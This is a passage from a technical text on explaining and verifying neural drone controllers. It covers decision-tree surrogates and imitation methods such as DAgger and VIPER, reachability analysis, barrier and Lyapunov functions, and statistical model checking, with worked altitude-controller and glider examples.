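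A tree predicts how strongly a neuron responds across the whole recording, while the concept search treats faint and strong responses alike. However, each rule in a tree can only join tests with "and", while the concept search allows "or", which describes a landing detector more naturally. On/off descriptions suit ReLU neurons because zero separates inactive from active. The same threshold is arbitrary for a tanh neuron, whose output changes fastest around zero.

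### Applying either method to a flight controller

In a controller that receives the estimated state, the first hidden layer needs neither method, because its weights already give an exact formula for each neuron. Trees become useful from the second layer on, and in recurrent networks. The 8 × 8 quadcopter network from Cao and colleagues, for example, has eight neurons in its second layer, so trees three tests deep would give at most 64 rules in total.

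The engineer then has to choose the variables that the rules may use. PX4's neural mode receives rows of a rotation matrix, but a rule about roll and pitch angles is much easier to read. The variables should also include useful combinations, such as height error plus a multiple of climb rate. Both methods use data from only one time step at a time, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge for theirs, so a neuron that responds to a gust half a second ago may appear to follow no rule. Adding recent averages, such as the mean velocity error over the past second, may let the program find one.

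Choosing the log takes as much care as choosing the variables. In a ten-minute log with a 10% minimum leaf size, each rule has to cover at least a minute of flight, so a two-second recovery from a gust can't have its own rule. The engineer can lower the minimum, fit separate trees to separate manoeuvres, or include more recoveries and less hovering in the log.

Wang and colleagues computed the variance and the accuracy of the named rules on the same recordings they used to fit the trees, which tends to make the results look better than they would on new flights. As with a linear probe, an engineer should measure how much of the variation in each activation the tree explains on flights that weren't used to fit it. If a tree with three levels of tests explains little of the variation and one with eight levels explains a lot, the deeper tree describes the neuron but is probably too complicated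 for a reviewer to use.

A rule taken from a tree needs the same silencing test as a label based on plots. Wang and colleagues came close to this test when they removed the driving neurons, and they learned more about the network from the removal than from any of their three scores.

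## Summarising or replacing the whole controller with a decision tree

A separate tree for each neuron still leaves the reader to work out how the neurons combine into a command. A single tree for the whole controller removes that step, because it takes in the drone's state and outputs the command directly. Engineers use such trees for three purposes:

| | What flies the drone | What the tree has to get right | What a proof about the tree covers |
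|---|---|---|---|
| Explanatory tree | the network | the network's commands, wherever a reader relies on the explanation | only the tree |
| Replacement tree | the tree | the flight itself | the controller that flies |
| Exact tree | either one | the network's command for every possible input | both |

A decision tree that suits one purpose may not suit another. A tree that replaces the network can disagree with it in many states and still fly the drone well. A tree that reproduces the network exactly may have millions of leaves, too many for anyone to read.

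### Tests and leaves

The trees fitted to single neurons used axis-aligned tests, which compare one variable with a threshold. An oblique test compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold. A leaf can be constant, always giving the same command, or linear, computing the command as a weighted sum of the state variables plus an offset.

A decision tree with oblique tests and linear leaves needs only two tests and three leaves to represent the two-neuron altitude controller. The tests check whether 2z + 3v is below 0 and whether it is above 1, and each leaf holds the linear formula for one of the controller's three activation patterns.

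A tree with axis-aligned tests and constant leaves must approximate the same slopes with many small steps. It would need roughly 900 leaves to stay within 0.1 m/s² of the network's output for height errors up to 1 metre and vertical speeds up to 0.5 m/s. But each test would be easier to understand than a weighted sum of a dozen measurements.

*Learning Programmatic Policies from ReLU Neural Networks* (Orfanos, 2023) compared these forms on simulated robots, limiting every tree to a depth of six. On Walker2d, a two-legged walking task, trees with axis-aligned tests and constant leaves earned an average reward of 711. Linear leaves raised this to 2,847, and trees with both linear leaves and oblique tests earned 4,829. On the four-legged Ant task, however, axis-aligned trees with linear leaves earned more than the oblique trees, 4,380 against 3,505. These results do not isolate the effect of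 oblique tests, because the axis-aligned trees imitated a larger network, while the oblique trees came from small networks trained directly with reinforcement learning.

Standard fitting programs handle only axis-aligned tests well, but they can make oblique tests if given extra variables that combine the original ones, such as 2z + 3v for the altitude controller's second neuron. Orfanos gave the program the totals from the network's first-layer neurons as extra variables, so that a test on one of them is an oblique test on the original state. In a version of Lunar Lander where the craft chooses among four engine actions, trees with these variables solved the task with two tests in a row and matched the network with three. Without the extra variables, trees needed eight tests in a row to solve the task and ten to match the network.

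### Why a ReLU network is already a tree

Because a feedforward ReLU network is linear within each activation pattern, a tree can reproduce it by testing whether each neuron is on and placing the matching linear formula at the end of each path. The first-layer tests are oblique because each neuron's total is a weighted sum of the inputs. Once the tree has determined which first-layer neurons are on, the second-layer totals are also weighted sums of the inputs, so the tree can test them in the same way.

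Orfanos proves that this construction gives exactly the network's output for any input. A network with n hidden neurons becomes a tree with 2ⁿ paths, each with n tests. The altitude controller has two hidden neurons, so its tree starts with four paths. The path with both neurons on is impossible, and removing it gives the three-leaf tree described above.

Many paths in a larger network are impossible too, but the number that remain can still be enormous. Each first-layer neuron divides the input space with a flat boundary, and n such boundaries cut a space with d dimensions into at most

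C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For the 64 first-layer neurons and 15 inputs of PX4's neural mode, the limit is about 220 trillion, before the second layer divides the regions further. Only a fraction of these regions will contain states that a drone can reach, but an exact tree has to include every region that the mathematics allows. Tanh networks, such as those of Cao and colleagues, have no linear cases to put in the leaves, so they have no exact tree of this kind.

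A very small network can give a readable tree. For a simulated car that has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, Orfanos trained a network with one hidden neuron and converted it to a tree with one test. The car's velocity dominated almost every term, so he simplified the tree by hand to a rule that pushes the car in the direction it is already moving. The average reward fell from 92.8 to 92.2, which is still above the 90 that counts as solving the task.

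For networks with 32 hidden neurons, Orfanos kept only the paths the network used in recorded episodes. Across eight tasks, this left about 240 to 6,200 of the four billion possible paths. The pruned trees performed well on most tasks, but they no longer match the network exactly. A state from an unrecorded situation can end up in a leaf fitted to very different conditions. For a drone, those situations include the emergencies that matter most in a safety review.

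### Exact trees and verification time

An exact tree can be useful even if nobody reads it. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, convert a network to a tree so that a verification program can check the tree while the network continues to run the machine. Their method covers ReLU networks that choose from a list of actions by computing a score for each and taking the highest. It works down from the root:

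1. Find a neuron that can be on for some of the inputs that reach this point and off for others, and split on that neuron.
2. If there is none, every score is now a linear formula. Split wherever the highest-scoring action can change.
3. If only one action can have the highest score, make a leaf for that action.

Before each split, the program solves a small optimisation problem (a linear program) to check both sides, so that it never creates a branch no input can reach. Chang and colleagues call the result a soft decision tree, but it behaves like an ordinary oblique tree because every input follows a single path. "Soft decision tree" usually means a tree that blends the outputs of several leaves.

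They tested two simulated tasks. They wanted to prove that the car reaches the hilltop in time in MountainCar, the rocking-car task with three actions, and that a pole on a cart is still upright after a fixed number of steps in CartPole. Their main method was reachability analysis, which computes a set containing every state that the closed loop can reach. Replacing the network with the tree made the analysis up to 21 times faster on MountainCar and up to twice as fast on CartPole. The speedup grew with the number of layers in the network. Converting each network to a tree took less than a minute.

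A tree is easier for the solver because it relates the action directly to the input. A network adds an intermediate variable and an on/off choice for every neuron, and the solver has to repeat them all for every time step. Chang and colleagues also tried to check all time steps in one calculation. For a network with a single hidden neuron, this took more than 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours) once there were more than 38 steps. With the equivalent three-leaf tree, the limit was 64 steps. On CartPole, neither the network nor the tree could get past 10 steps.

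The speed-ups are encouraging, but Chang and colleagues measured them by comparing two inputs to their own solver, and left comparisons with specialised network verifiers to future work. The MountainCar proof also covered only starting positions between −0.11 and −0.10, on a track 1.8 units long. The researchers describe the growth in tree size as polynomial in the width of the network, which is true if the number of inputs stays fixed. But the exponent in their upper limit is the number of inputs multiplied by the number of hidden layers. In a network with two hidden layers, doubling the width therefore multiplies the limit by 16 for MountainCar's two inputs, and by about 17 million for a quadcopter with 12 inputs.

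*dtControl* (2020) converts formally verified controllers from two other tools into decision trees while preserving their guarantees. Some verified controllers permit several safe actions in each state, so the tool can choose whichever action makes the tree simplest. In five of the eight case studies with such controllers, the trees had fewer than ten tests. This approach starts from a verified controller, but most neural flight controllers have not been formally verified.

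### A surrogate that matches every log and flies away

When an exact tree is too large, an engineer can instead record some flights and fit a smaller tree to the network's commands. This can go badly wrong with the altitude controller. Suppose the engineer logs descents that begin with v = −z, such as one metre too high and sinking at 1 m/s. The sum 2z + 3v then equals −z, so only the first neuron is on, and the command is exactly z. At the next step the height error is 0.9z and the velocity is −0.9z, so the drone stays on the line v = −z all the way down.

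Every record in this log fits the formula a = z, so a surrogate with one leaf and one variable matches the network perfectly, even on descents held back for testing. But if the drone starts at rest one metre above its target, the network commands −1 m/s² and the surrogate commands +1 m/s². Under the surrogate, the drone climbs, and it accelerates upwards faster the higher it gets. It is 2 metres too high after 1.4 seconds and almost 9 metres too high after 3 seconds, when the error is growing by about 10% at every step.

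This surrogate would be useless in practice, even on the logged course. If the drone starts one centimetre above the line, at z = 1.01 and v = −1, it approaches its target and then turns back. After 5 seconds it is 0.59 metres too high and climbing.

Other formulas fit the same log equally well, and they behave in completely different ways:

| Controller | Error on the logged descents | From rest, 1 m above | From rest, 1 m below |
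|---|---|---|---|
| a = z | 0 | climbs away | sinks away |
| a = −v | 0 | stays 1 m above | stays 1 m below |
| a = −2z − 3v | 0 | settles at the target | settles at the target |
| The network | not applicable | settles at the target | settles 0.5 m above |

The formula a = −2z − 3v would be the best replacement because it flies better than the network. But it would mislead as an explanation, because it has no dead zone. A reviewer who studied the formula instead of the network would not learn that the network can leave the drone hovering half a metre too high.

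### DAgger and VIPER

Behaviour cloning has the same weakness when it trains a network, and the remedy is the one that Eschmann and colleagues used for RAPTOR: the imitator flies, and its teacher corrects it. The standard algorithm is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Fly the network and record each state with the network's command.
2. Fit a tree to the records.
3. Fly the tree, and compute what the network would have commanded in every state along the way.
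4. Add these states and commands to the records, fit a new tree, and repeat from step 3.
5. Keep the tree that performs best in separate test flights.

In the altitude example, the drone starts from rest at z = 1 under the control of the surrogate a = z and reaches (1, 0.1) and (1.01, 0.2) in the next two steps. In these three states the surrogate commanded about +1, while the network would have commanded −1, −1.3 and −1.62. The new records rule out a = z as a formula for the whole controller.

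One round may not be enough. A program could fit all the data so far with a single test on the sign of v, using a = z when the drone is sinking and a = 1 − 2z − 3v otherwise. From the same start, this tree would push down and up on alternate steps, and the drone would sink by only about a centimetre every fifth of a second. The next round would add the states this tree reaches to the data and expose that error too.

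In *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Paleja, Niu and colleagues compare trees fitted with and without DAgger to the same large network. On Inverted Pendulum, where a cart has to balance a pole for up to 1,000 steps, a tree with 256 leaves fitted to logged states lasted 155 steps on average, while a DAgger tree with only 32 leaves lasted 793. In a traffic task where cars drive in a single-lane ring, however, the two trees performed almost equally. Logged data can be enough when the task keeps the controller near the logged states, but an engineer can only find out by flying the tree.

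DAgger also has a weakness, which is that performance can drop sharply between trees trained only a few rounds apart. *Imitation learning from neural networks with continuous action spaces using regression trees* (Cichocki, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, used DAgger to train trees with constant leaves to imitate networks on three simulated tasks. On the pendulum task, where runs could last up to 10,000 steps, one tree achieved the perfect score of 10,000, and a few rounds later another scored 597. The two trees looked very similar and had comparably low average error on the training data.

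Cichocki's explanation is that a successful tree keeps the pole upright, so its flights add thousands of easy states to the training data and hardly any in which the pole is about to fall. The next tree can then get those few critical states wrong with almost no increase in its average error. Once it starts dropping the pole, its failures add more critical states to the data, and performance recovers. A reviewer comparing the two diagrams could easily approve the bad tree.

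VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, modifies DAgger to concentrate on states where a mistake is costly. It gives each state s the weight

weight(s) = Q(s, network's action) − lowest Q(s, a) over all actions a

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the network. VIPER then draws its training data at random, choosing each state with a probability proportional to its weight. If the best and worst actions lead to rewards of 1,000 and 998 in a calm state, its weight is 2. If they lead to 1,000 and 5 in a state where the pole is about to fall, the weight is 995, and the tree sees that state about 500 times as often.

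Cichocki recommends VIPER for the pendulum problem but did not test it. Applying VIPER to a flight controller may take extra work because not every training method produces the Q values it needs. Evolution strategies do not, and PPO, which trained PX4's neural mode, estimates the value of states rather than of individual commands. The engineer could instead estimate Q values in a simulator by trying several commands in each state and letting the network fly the drone from there.

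Cichocki also found that trees with 12 leaves matched the network on the pendulum and on Swimmer, in which a jointed robot propels itself forward. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot with 11 measurements and 3 motor commands, the network scored 3,766, while trees with fewer than 50 leaves scored below 1,000. Even trees with 1,000 leaves scored only about 3,000. A quadcopter has at least as many measurements and four motor commands, and it also fails abruptly when it loses its balance. Small trees with constant leaves are therefore unlikely to fly one by commanding its rotors, although they might control a single slow axis such as altitude.

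### Trees trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can also train a replacement tree directly, without a network to imitate. This is difficult because training adjusts each parameter according to how a small change would affect the reward, and a small change to a threshold usually doesn't change which side of it a state falls on.

Earlier methods trained a soft tree, which blends the outputs of all its leaves so that its output changes smoothly with every parameter. They then hardened the tree by keeping only the variable with the largest weight in each test and replacing each blend with a yes-or-no choice. Hardening can ruin the controller. In the altitude controller's exact tree, it would reduce the test 2z + 3v > 1 to 3v > 1, or v > 0.33, and the test 2z + 3v < 0 to v < 0. A drone at rest would then receive no command at any height.

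Paleja and colleagues avoid the mismatch by hardening the tree at every training step. Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs) always act through single-variable tests with yes-or-no answers, so the tree that earns the reward is the tree that will later control the machine. Only the calculation of how to adjust the parameters uses the smooth version. Each leaf is a linear controller that can use all the variables or just a chosen number of them. These are some of their results, with the number of leaves in brackets:

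| Controller | Lunar Lander | Lane keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Tree fitted to logged states | −286 (256) | −359 (256) |
| Tree fitted with DAgger | 124 (32) | 263 (16) |
| Soft tree, hardened after training | −452 (8) | −43,526 (16) |
| ICCT, constant leaves | 192 (32) | 374 (16) |
| ICCT, two variables per leaf | 258 (8) | 459 (16) |
| ICCT, all variables in each leaf | 301 (8) | 477 (16) |
| Network with about 69,000 parameters | 299 | 478 |

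The soft trees had scored 226 and 465 before hardening, so the conversion caused the collapse, not poor training. The ICCTs with full linear leaves matched the large network, and two variables per leaf were enough for most of the gain over constant leaves. Two-variable leaves are a useful compromise because a reviewer can read "thrust depends on height error and climb rate" much more easily than a sum of all the measurements.

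Paleja and colleagues also note that programs can verify trees like these in time proportional to their size, while verifying a neural network can take exponentially longer in the worst case. That advantage applies only to checking the controller without the equations of flight.

An ICCT's designer has to fix the shape of the tree before training. *SPLIT-PO* (Hellouin de Menibus, 2025), another Delft bachelor's thesis, removes unnecessary tests during training. Each test has a gate that is either open or closed. If the gate is closed, every state takes the right-hand branch, and the left-hand branch disappears from the tree. Training subtracts a small penalty from the reward for each open gate, so a test stays only if it increases the reward by more than the penalty.

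The best SPLIT-PO controller for Lunar Lander scored 285, compared with 287 for a large network and 279 for Hellouin de Menibus's own version of an eight-leaf ICCT. The SPLIT-PO controller had only one leaf, so it was not really a tree. All its tests had closed, leaving one linear formula for each of the two engine commands, with a smooth limit on the output. The reported 221 parameters include the closed branches, and the active part has only 16 weights and two offsets.

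Lunar Lander is a popular benchmark for readable controllers, but this result shows that a single linear controller can solve it. Solving it is therefore weak evidence that trees can represent complicated behaviour. Anyone who wants a tree for a drone should first try a tree with one leaf, which is a single linear controller, because if that flies as well as the network, adding branching tests only makes the controller more complex.

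SPLIT-PO also needed more training than the network, about 1,000 episodes on Lunar Lander compared with 750. With only one variable per leaf, it scored 130, well below the 200 that counts as success. Hellouin de Menibus warns that a readable policy can still be unsafe. Most of the evidence for ICCTs and SPLIT-PO comes from simulation. Paleja and colleagues also used an ICCT to drive a real wheeled robot among 13 others on a figure-eight track, but this is a much easier test than flight.

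### Formulas in place of trees

A short formula, such as the altitude controller's linear command plus a limited correction, can be easier to read than a tree. Symbolic regression searches for such formulas by combining variables, constants and operations, then scoring each candidate on its error and length. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network instead learns a one-variable curve for each connection, which a person can plot or replace with a formula. Three curves would be enough for the altitude controller: 2z, 3v, and one that turns their sum into a command.

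Engineers may find a familiar form even more useful than a short one. Orfanos trained a network with one hidden neuron to set the gains of a PID controller for swinging up a pendulum and balancing it. He penalised large output weights, which pushed the gains towards constants. The resulting program had one oblique test, and only the integral gain differed between its two branches. Its average score over 1,000 episodes was −163, somewhat worse than the −138 of his deeper oblique trees. An engineer who knows PID control could examine each branch with standard methods, but would then have to study the switching between them.

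Formulas need the same scrutiny as trees. The surrogate a = z is the shortest formula that fits the logged descents, so a search that favours short formulas would be especially likely to return it.

### How to judge a surrogate

Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an early framework for comparing surrogates. It used four measures: how often the surrogate chose the network's action on a grid of states, how much reward it earned, how many parameters it had, and how far its reward differed from the network's when both started from the same states. For m starting states, the last measure is

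error = √[average of (V_network(s) − V_surrogate(s))²] / largest |V_surrogate(s)|

where V(s) is the total reward earned from starting state s.

On MountainCar, agreement with the network's actions predicted a tree's performance better than this error did. On CartPole, soft trees showed no such clear relationship. Dahlin and colleagues suggest the grid contained many states a competent controller never reaches. A tree with only three tests earned the maximum CartPole reward when the pole started nearly upright. On a car-racing task, trees agreed almost perfectly with the network on held-out camera frames, but those frames came from a random split of a few laps that always began at the same point. The framework didn't use DAgger, and Dahlin and colleagues left measures of closed-loop behaviour to future work.

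For a drone, the procedure should put more weight on flight and on unusual states:

1. State whether the tree is meant to explain the network, replace it or equal it, and define the operating region.
2. Measure the difference between the tree's and the network's commands on whole flights that weren't used for fitting. Report the largest differences as well as the average, in physical units.
3. Repeat the measurement on off-nominal states, such as large tilts, recoveries from gusts and height errors on both sides of the target. Include the states that the tree reaches when it flies.
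4. Fly the tree and the network in simulation from the same starts with the same disturbances. Compare their total reward, their worst deviations and how often each breaks a limit.
5. Count the leaves, the tests on the longest path, and the variables in each test and leaf.
6. Refit the tree several times with different flights and random seeds. Check whether the main tests, the thresholds and the flight results stay similar.

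The third step would have shown immediately that the surrogate a = z is wrong, because its command is off by 2 m/s² at z = 1, v = 0. Following the sixth step would have alerted Cichocki's reviewer to the problem with the two pendulum trees.

How to weigh the results depends on the tree's purpose. A tree that replaces the controller can be acceptable despite large differences in command, as long as it flies safely. Large differences rule out a tree meant to explain the controller, even if it flies well, as the formula without the dead zone showed. For an exact tree, any difference larger than rounding error means the conversion has a fault.

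For a small ReLU network, an engineer can find the largest difference between the network's command and the tree's over the whole operating region, instead of estimating it from samples. If the tree has constant or linear leaves, this difference is linear wherever the leaf and the activation pattern stay the same. If each such region has flat sides, the largest difference within it occurs at a corner, and an optimisation program can search for it.

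If a replacement for the altitude controller always stays within 0.1 m/s² of the network's output, the drone moves as though the network were flying it in a small, changing wind. A constant error of 0.1 m/s² would shift the drone's resting height, just as a steady wind causing the same acceleration would. The comparison holds only while the drone stays in the region where the engineer established the 0.1 m/s² limit.

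## Checking the closed loop by proof and by simulation

Engineers can check whether a drone stays safe by bounding the network's output, computing every state the drone can reach, finding a function that proves the drone cannot leave a safe set of states, or running many random simulations. These methods establish different things, and all but the first depend on a model of the drone.

### Turning "safe" into a checkable statement

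A checkable statement has to fix where the drone starts, what disturbs it, how long it flies and which states it must avoid. Here is one for the two-neuron altitude controller:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Starting states | height error from −1 to 1 m, climb rate from −0.5 to 0.5 m/s |
| Disturbances | wind that accelerates the drone by up to 1.5 m/s² up or down, and may change at every step |
| Time horizon | unlimited |
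| Forbidden states | more than 2 m from the target height |

The first two rows make up the operating region. Many statements also include a goal, such as settling within 10 centimetres of the target, because a drone can avoid most forbidden states by never taking off. Researchers call the combination of a goal and forbidden states a reach-avoid property.

A poor choice in any row can make the statement much weaker than it sounds. If the altitude controller's first neuron is inactive, a drone that starts at rest a metre too high sinks past its target and keeps sinking. The controller would still pass a ten-second check of the 2-metre limit, because after ten seconds the drone is only 1.6 metres below its target.

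The methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it establishes | Time covered | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network bounds | limits on the commands for a set of inputs | one moment | the weights |
| Reachability analysis | no start in the region leads to a forbidden state | a fixed number of steps | the weights, the equations of motion and limits on the disturbances |
| Barrier function | the same | unlimited | the same, plus a suitable function |
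| Lyapunov function | the drone settles at its target | unlimited | the same, plus a suitable function |
| Statistical model checking | failures are rarer than a stated probability | a fixed number of steps | a simulator, and probabilities for the starts and disturbances |

### Bounds on the network alone

In every activation pattern of the altitude controller, the command either stays constant or changes by 2 m/s² for each metre of height error and 3 m/s² for each metre per second of climb rate. For any input, an error of 0.1 metres in the measured height therefore changes the command by at most 0.2 m/s². This bound is useful for judging the effect of sensor noise.

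The bound doesn't show that the drone will fly. Swapping the signs of the two output weights leaves the bound unchanged, but the new controller pushes a drone that is too high even higher.

### One step of reachability analysis

Reachability analysis starts with a set of states and computes a set that contains every state the drone can be in one step later, then repeats this from the new set. The computed sets usually also include states the drone can't reach. If none of them contains a forbidden state, this proves that the drone can't reach one during the steps computed. If one does, the result is undecided, because the drone may not be able to reach that forbidden state.

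If the altitude controller receives z between 0.9 and 1.1 and v between −0.1 and 0.1, then 2z + 3v is between 1.5 and 2.5, so the first neuron is off and the second outputs between 0.5 and 1.5. The command a is therefore between −1.5 and −0.5 m/s². The next velocity is v + 0.1a, and adding the lowest values together and the highest values together gives a range from −0.25 to 0.05.

The true range is narrower. Only the second neuron is on anywhere in this box, so the command is exactly 1 − 2z − 3v, and

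next v = v + 0.1 × (1 − 2z − 3v) = 0.1 − 0.2z + 0.7v

This runs from −0.19 to −0.01. The first calculation allowed the drone to have its highest climb rate and its weakest downward command at once. That combination never occurs, because the network pushes down harder when the drone climbs faster.

Each step starts from the enlarged set that the previous step produced, so the slack accumulates. These are the ranges for the climb rate over half a second:

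| Time | Plain intervals | Exact step, new box each time | True range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | −0.250 to 0.050 | −0.190 to −0.010 | −0.190 to −0.010 |
| 0.2 s | −0.387 to 0.047 | −0.255 to −0.085 | −0.251 to −0.089 |
| 0.5 s | −0.801 to 0.091 | −0.349 to −0.177 | −0.322 to −0.204 |

The true range narrows from 0.2 m/s at the start to 0.12 m/s, while the plain intervals widen to 0.89 m/s. The bounds in the middle column are still somewhat wider than the true range, because a box contains heights and speeds that never occur together. After 0.2 seconds, one corner of that box has 2z + 3v = 0.98, where the second neuron is off, although no flight from the starting box switches it off that early.

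Tools reduce the slack by splitting the starting set, or by calculating several steps together to preserve the links between height and speed. In the first step above, analysing negative and positive climb rates separately narrows the combined plain interval to between −0.22 and 0.02, which removes half the slack.

A fixed activation pattern makes analysis easier because the network is then a single linear formula, as in the worked step. If a neuron could be either on or off, the tool has to analyse both cases or enclose the bend in the ReLU between straight lines. When the neuron's total ranges from −1 to 1, the usual enclosure allows an output of up to 0.5 where the true output is 0. A smaller network has fewer neurons that could be undecided, but a large network with very few undecided neurons can be easier to analyse than a small one with many.

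### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function assigns a number to every state. The number is at most 1 in every starting state and above 1 in every forbidden state, and if it is at most 1 before a step, it is still at most 1 after it. If such a function exists, the drone never reaches a forbidden state, however long it flies.

The altitude controller has one that fits on a few lines. Its command is −(2z + 3v) + c, where the correction c always lies between 0 and 1. Let p stand for 2z + v, and let w be the acceleration from the wind. Substituting these into the equations of motion gives

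next z = 0.8z + 0.1p

next p = 0.9p + 0.1c + 0.1w

Suppose z lies within ±1.25 and p within ±2.5. After one step, |z| is at most 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 1.25. In the worst wind of 1.5 m/s², |p| is at most 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 2.5. Both are still within their limits, so they stay there at every later step. All the starting states in the table are within these limits, so the drone never strays more than 1.25 metres from its target, and the statement is true. The barrier function is the larger of |z|/1.25 and |p|/2.5.

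A Lyapunov function proves that the drone settles at the target. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and falls at every step. The altitude controller has no such function because a drone hovering 0.3 metres too high gets no command. Its state stays the same, so no function of that state can fall. Setting the second neuron's bias to 0 removes this dead zone and makes c zero. In still air, each step then shrinks p by 10% and z + v by 20%, so p² + (z + v)² falls by at least 19% and is a Lyapunov function.

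Finding these functions for a quadcopter is much harder. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) presents one for a linear controller on a linear model of the drone. The function is the quadratic sᵀPs, where s is the drone's state, and an optimisation program chooses the matrix P and the controller gains together. States with sᵀPs ≤ 1 form an ellipsoid that the modelled drone never leaves. The model omits nonlinear effects and disturbances. On the real quadcopter, this certified controller was slow to complete a waypoint course and failed when a powerful fan blew at the drone.

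Researchers also train networks to serve as barrier functions. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) checks the barrier conditions for two systems that move in two dimensions, over stated ranges of speed, obstacle size and distance from the obstacle. Its simulations also include a quadcopter.

Even a computer-checked proof applies only to the equations it uses. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026) notes that some of its proofs cover a step-by-step model and do not connect it to continuous motion. The altitude proof has the same gap, because its model moves the drone at its old velocity for a tenth of a second before applying the new one.

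### Statistical model checking and its sample size

Statistical model checking replaces the proof with random simulations. The engineer chooses probability distributions for the starting states and disturbances, simulates many independent flights and counts the failures. The simulator can be as complicated as necessary, since nobody has to analyse its equations.

If the true failure probability is ε, the chance that N runs all succeed is (1 − ε)ᴺ. To claim with 99% confidence that failures are no more common than ε, the engineer needs this chance to be at most 1%:

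N ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 1%, this gives 458.2, so 459 runs without a failure are enough. The number grows in inverse proportion to the probability claimed:

| Failure probability claimed | Runs needed with no failure |
|---|---|
| 1% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 4,605,168 |

Extra confidence requires far fewer additional runs. Raising it from 99% to 99.9% at ε = 1% increases the number of runs from 459 to 688. If the engineer decides in advance to tolerate one failure, 99% confidence requires 662 runs at the same ε.

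The probability is per run, so if each run lasts 20 seconds, a 1% failure probability allows nearly two failures per hour of flight. It is also an average over the chosen scenarios. A controller that fails in every fast descent near the ground could still pass if those descents make up a small enough share of the scenarios. For example, a controller that fails in 0.5% of scenarios has a one in ten chance of passing all 459 runs.

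Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026), in *SMC-ES*, applied such a test to 25 published reinforcement learning policies for four simulated walking and hopping robots, and only six passed. They also certified, with 99% confidence, that their own policy for a humanoid robot fails in at most 1% of scenarios. This is weaker than their description of the policy as guaranteed never to fall, whatever the robot's initial state.

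### Retraining on counterexamples

Each random run that fails in the simulator gives a precise record of a situation that the network can't handle. Like Cao and colleagues, *SMC-ES* adds the failed scenarios to the training set, retrains the network and tests it again. After the first round, it makes smaller changes to the weights and scores each altered network by its worst results instead of its average. The test also allows the reward to fall slightly below the lowest value seen in training.

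The loop may never end, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable policy exists. The engineer therefore has to set a computing budget. Repeated testing also weakens confidence in the result. If a loop produced 100 networks that each failed in 1% of scenarios, there would be a 63% chance that at least one passed a 459-run test by luck. *SMC-ES* uses the same confidence setting in every round, but its accepted policies passed well over 1,000 runs in a row. A network that fails 1% of the time has less than a one in 20,000 chance of passing 1,000 runs, so a lucky pass remains unlikely even over many rounds. Other projects can take the simple precaution of running one large, final test after training has ended.

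Curcio, Cao and Caccamo enlarge the region of starting states by stretching the certified ellipsoid along one axis at a time. If retraining doesn't produce a network that passes, they restore the last one that did and stop stretching that axis. The final guarantee applies only to the last network and region that passed.

For the quadcopter, the final region was 224 times as large as the certified ellipsoid. The state has 12 dimensions, so if the figure compares volumes, each axis grew by a factor of about 1.57 on average. Four policies trained with variants of soft actor-critic failed in 5% to 48% of scenarios in the original region and in 15% to 54% in the enlarged one.

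Curcio and colleagues flew only certified or statistically checked controllers on the real quadcopter. The network trained with sensor and motor noise followed the course most accurately, with and without the fan. They also tested two first-stage networks, which had passed the check on the original region, in the drone manufacturer's more detailed simulator, and neither completed the course. They conclude that a larger verified region is essential for flying on real hardware, but the first-stage networks had also trained for less time, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of region size from that of training time. It does show that a controller can pass in one simulator and fail in another.

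### The gliding drone

Kessler and colleagues tried to verify the controller for their seed-inspired glider with two kinds of tool. The controller is a neural network with 77 parameters. Its six inputs are two velocities, the rotation rate, the pitch angle and two positions. It has three hidden layers of 6, 4 and 1 ReLU neurons, and its one output sets the position of the centre of mass every half second. The glider should follow a line that descends at 45 degrees.

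The first tool, Marabou, checks a network without the equations of flight. The researchers used it through Vehicle, a language for writing specifications, to check five properties:

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. If the glider is above the line by at least y*, the network pitches it down | holds only for y* of 46 or more |
| 2. If it is below the line by at least y*, the network pitches it up | holds only for y* of 42 or more |
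| 3. If it is close to the line at a middling pitch angle, the command is middling too | failed at every distance tried |
| 4. If it is just above the line, pitching down quickly and moving fast, the network pitches it up | passed at every distance tried |
| 5. A small change to a recorded input changes the output only slightly | depends on the limits chosen |

The horizontal positions in the data span only about 41 units, so the first two results give almost no information about how closely the glider follows the line. Kessler and colleagues call the guaranteed region too wide to be useful.

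They then retrained the network on altered inputs. In each training round, a program searched near every recorded state for the change that affected the output most, and training penalised steep responses. This lowered the first threshold from 46 to 30. Two other networks, trained on logical versions of the properties, reached 30 and 27. The second threshold stayed at 42 for all three networks.

The properties may be part of the problem. The altitude controller correctly pushes down on a drone that is below its target but climbing fast. If a rule such as "push up when at least y* below the target" had to hold at climb rates up to 5 m/s, the controller would violate it for any y* under 7 metres. The first two glider properties also cover every combination of speed, angle and position within the range of the data, including many that may never occur in flight. A large threshold could therefore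 partly reflect sensible braking.

The fifth property has a different weakness in that a smaller allowed input change permits a larger output change. Kessler and colleagues limited the output change to L*/ε, where ε is the largest allowed input change. At ε = 0.00001 and L* = 0.00001, the limit is 1, and both networks passed at every recorded state. In a harder test, which allowed the inputs to change by 0.001 and the output by 0.01, the original network passed at 17.0% of the states and the retrained one at 23.9%.

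The second tool, CORA, performs reachability analysis on the network and the flight equations together. For starting heights from 1.43 to 4.29, with the other five variables fixed, CORA proved that the retrained network would have the glider within 2 units of its line after 20 seconds. It did not prove this for the original network. The retrained network's less steep response may not be the only reason, because the two networks may also have differed in how well they flew.

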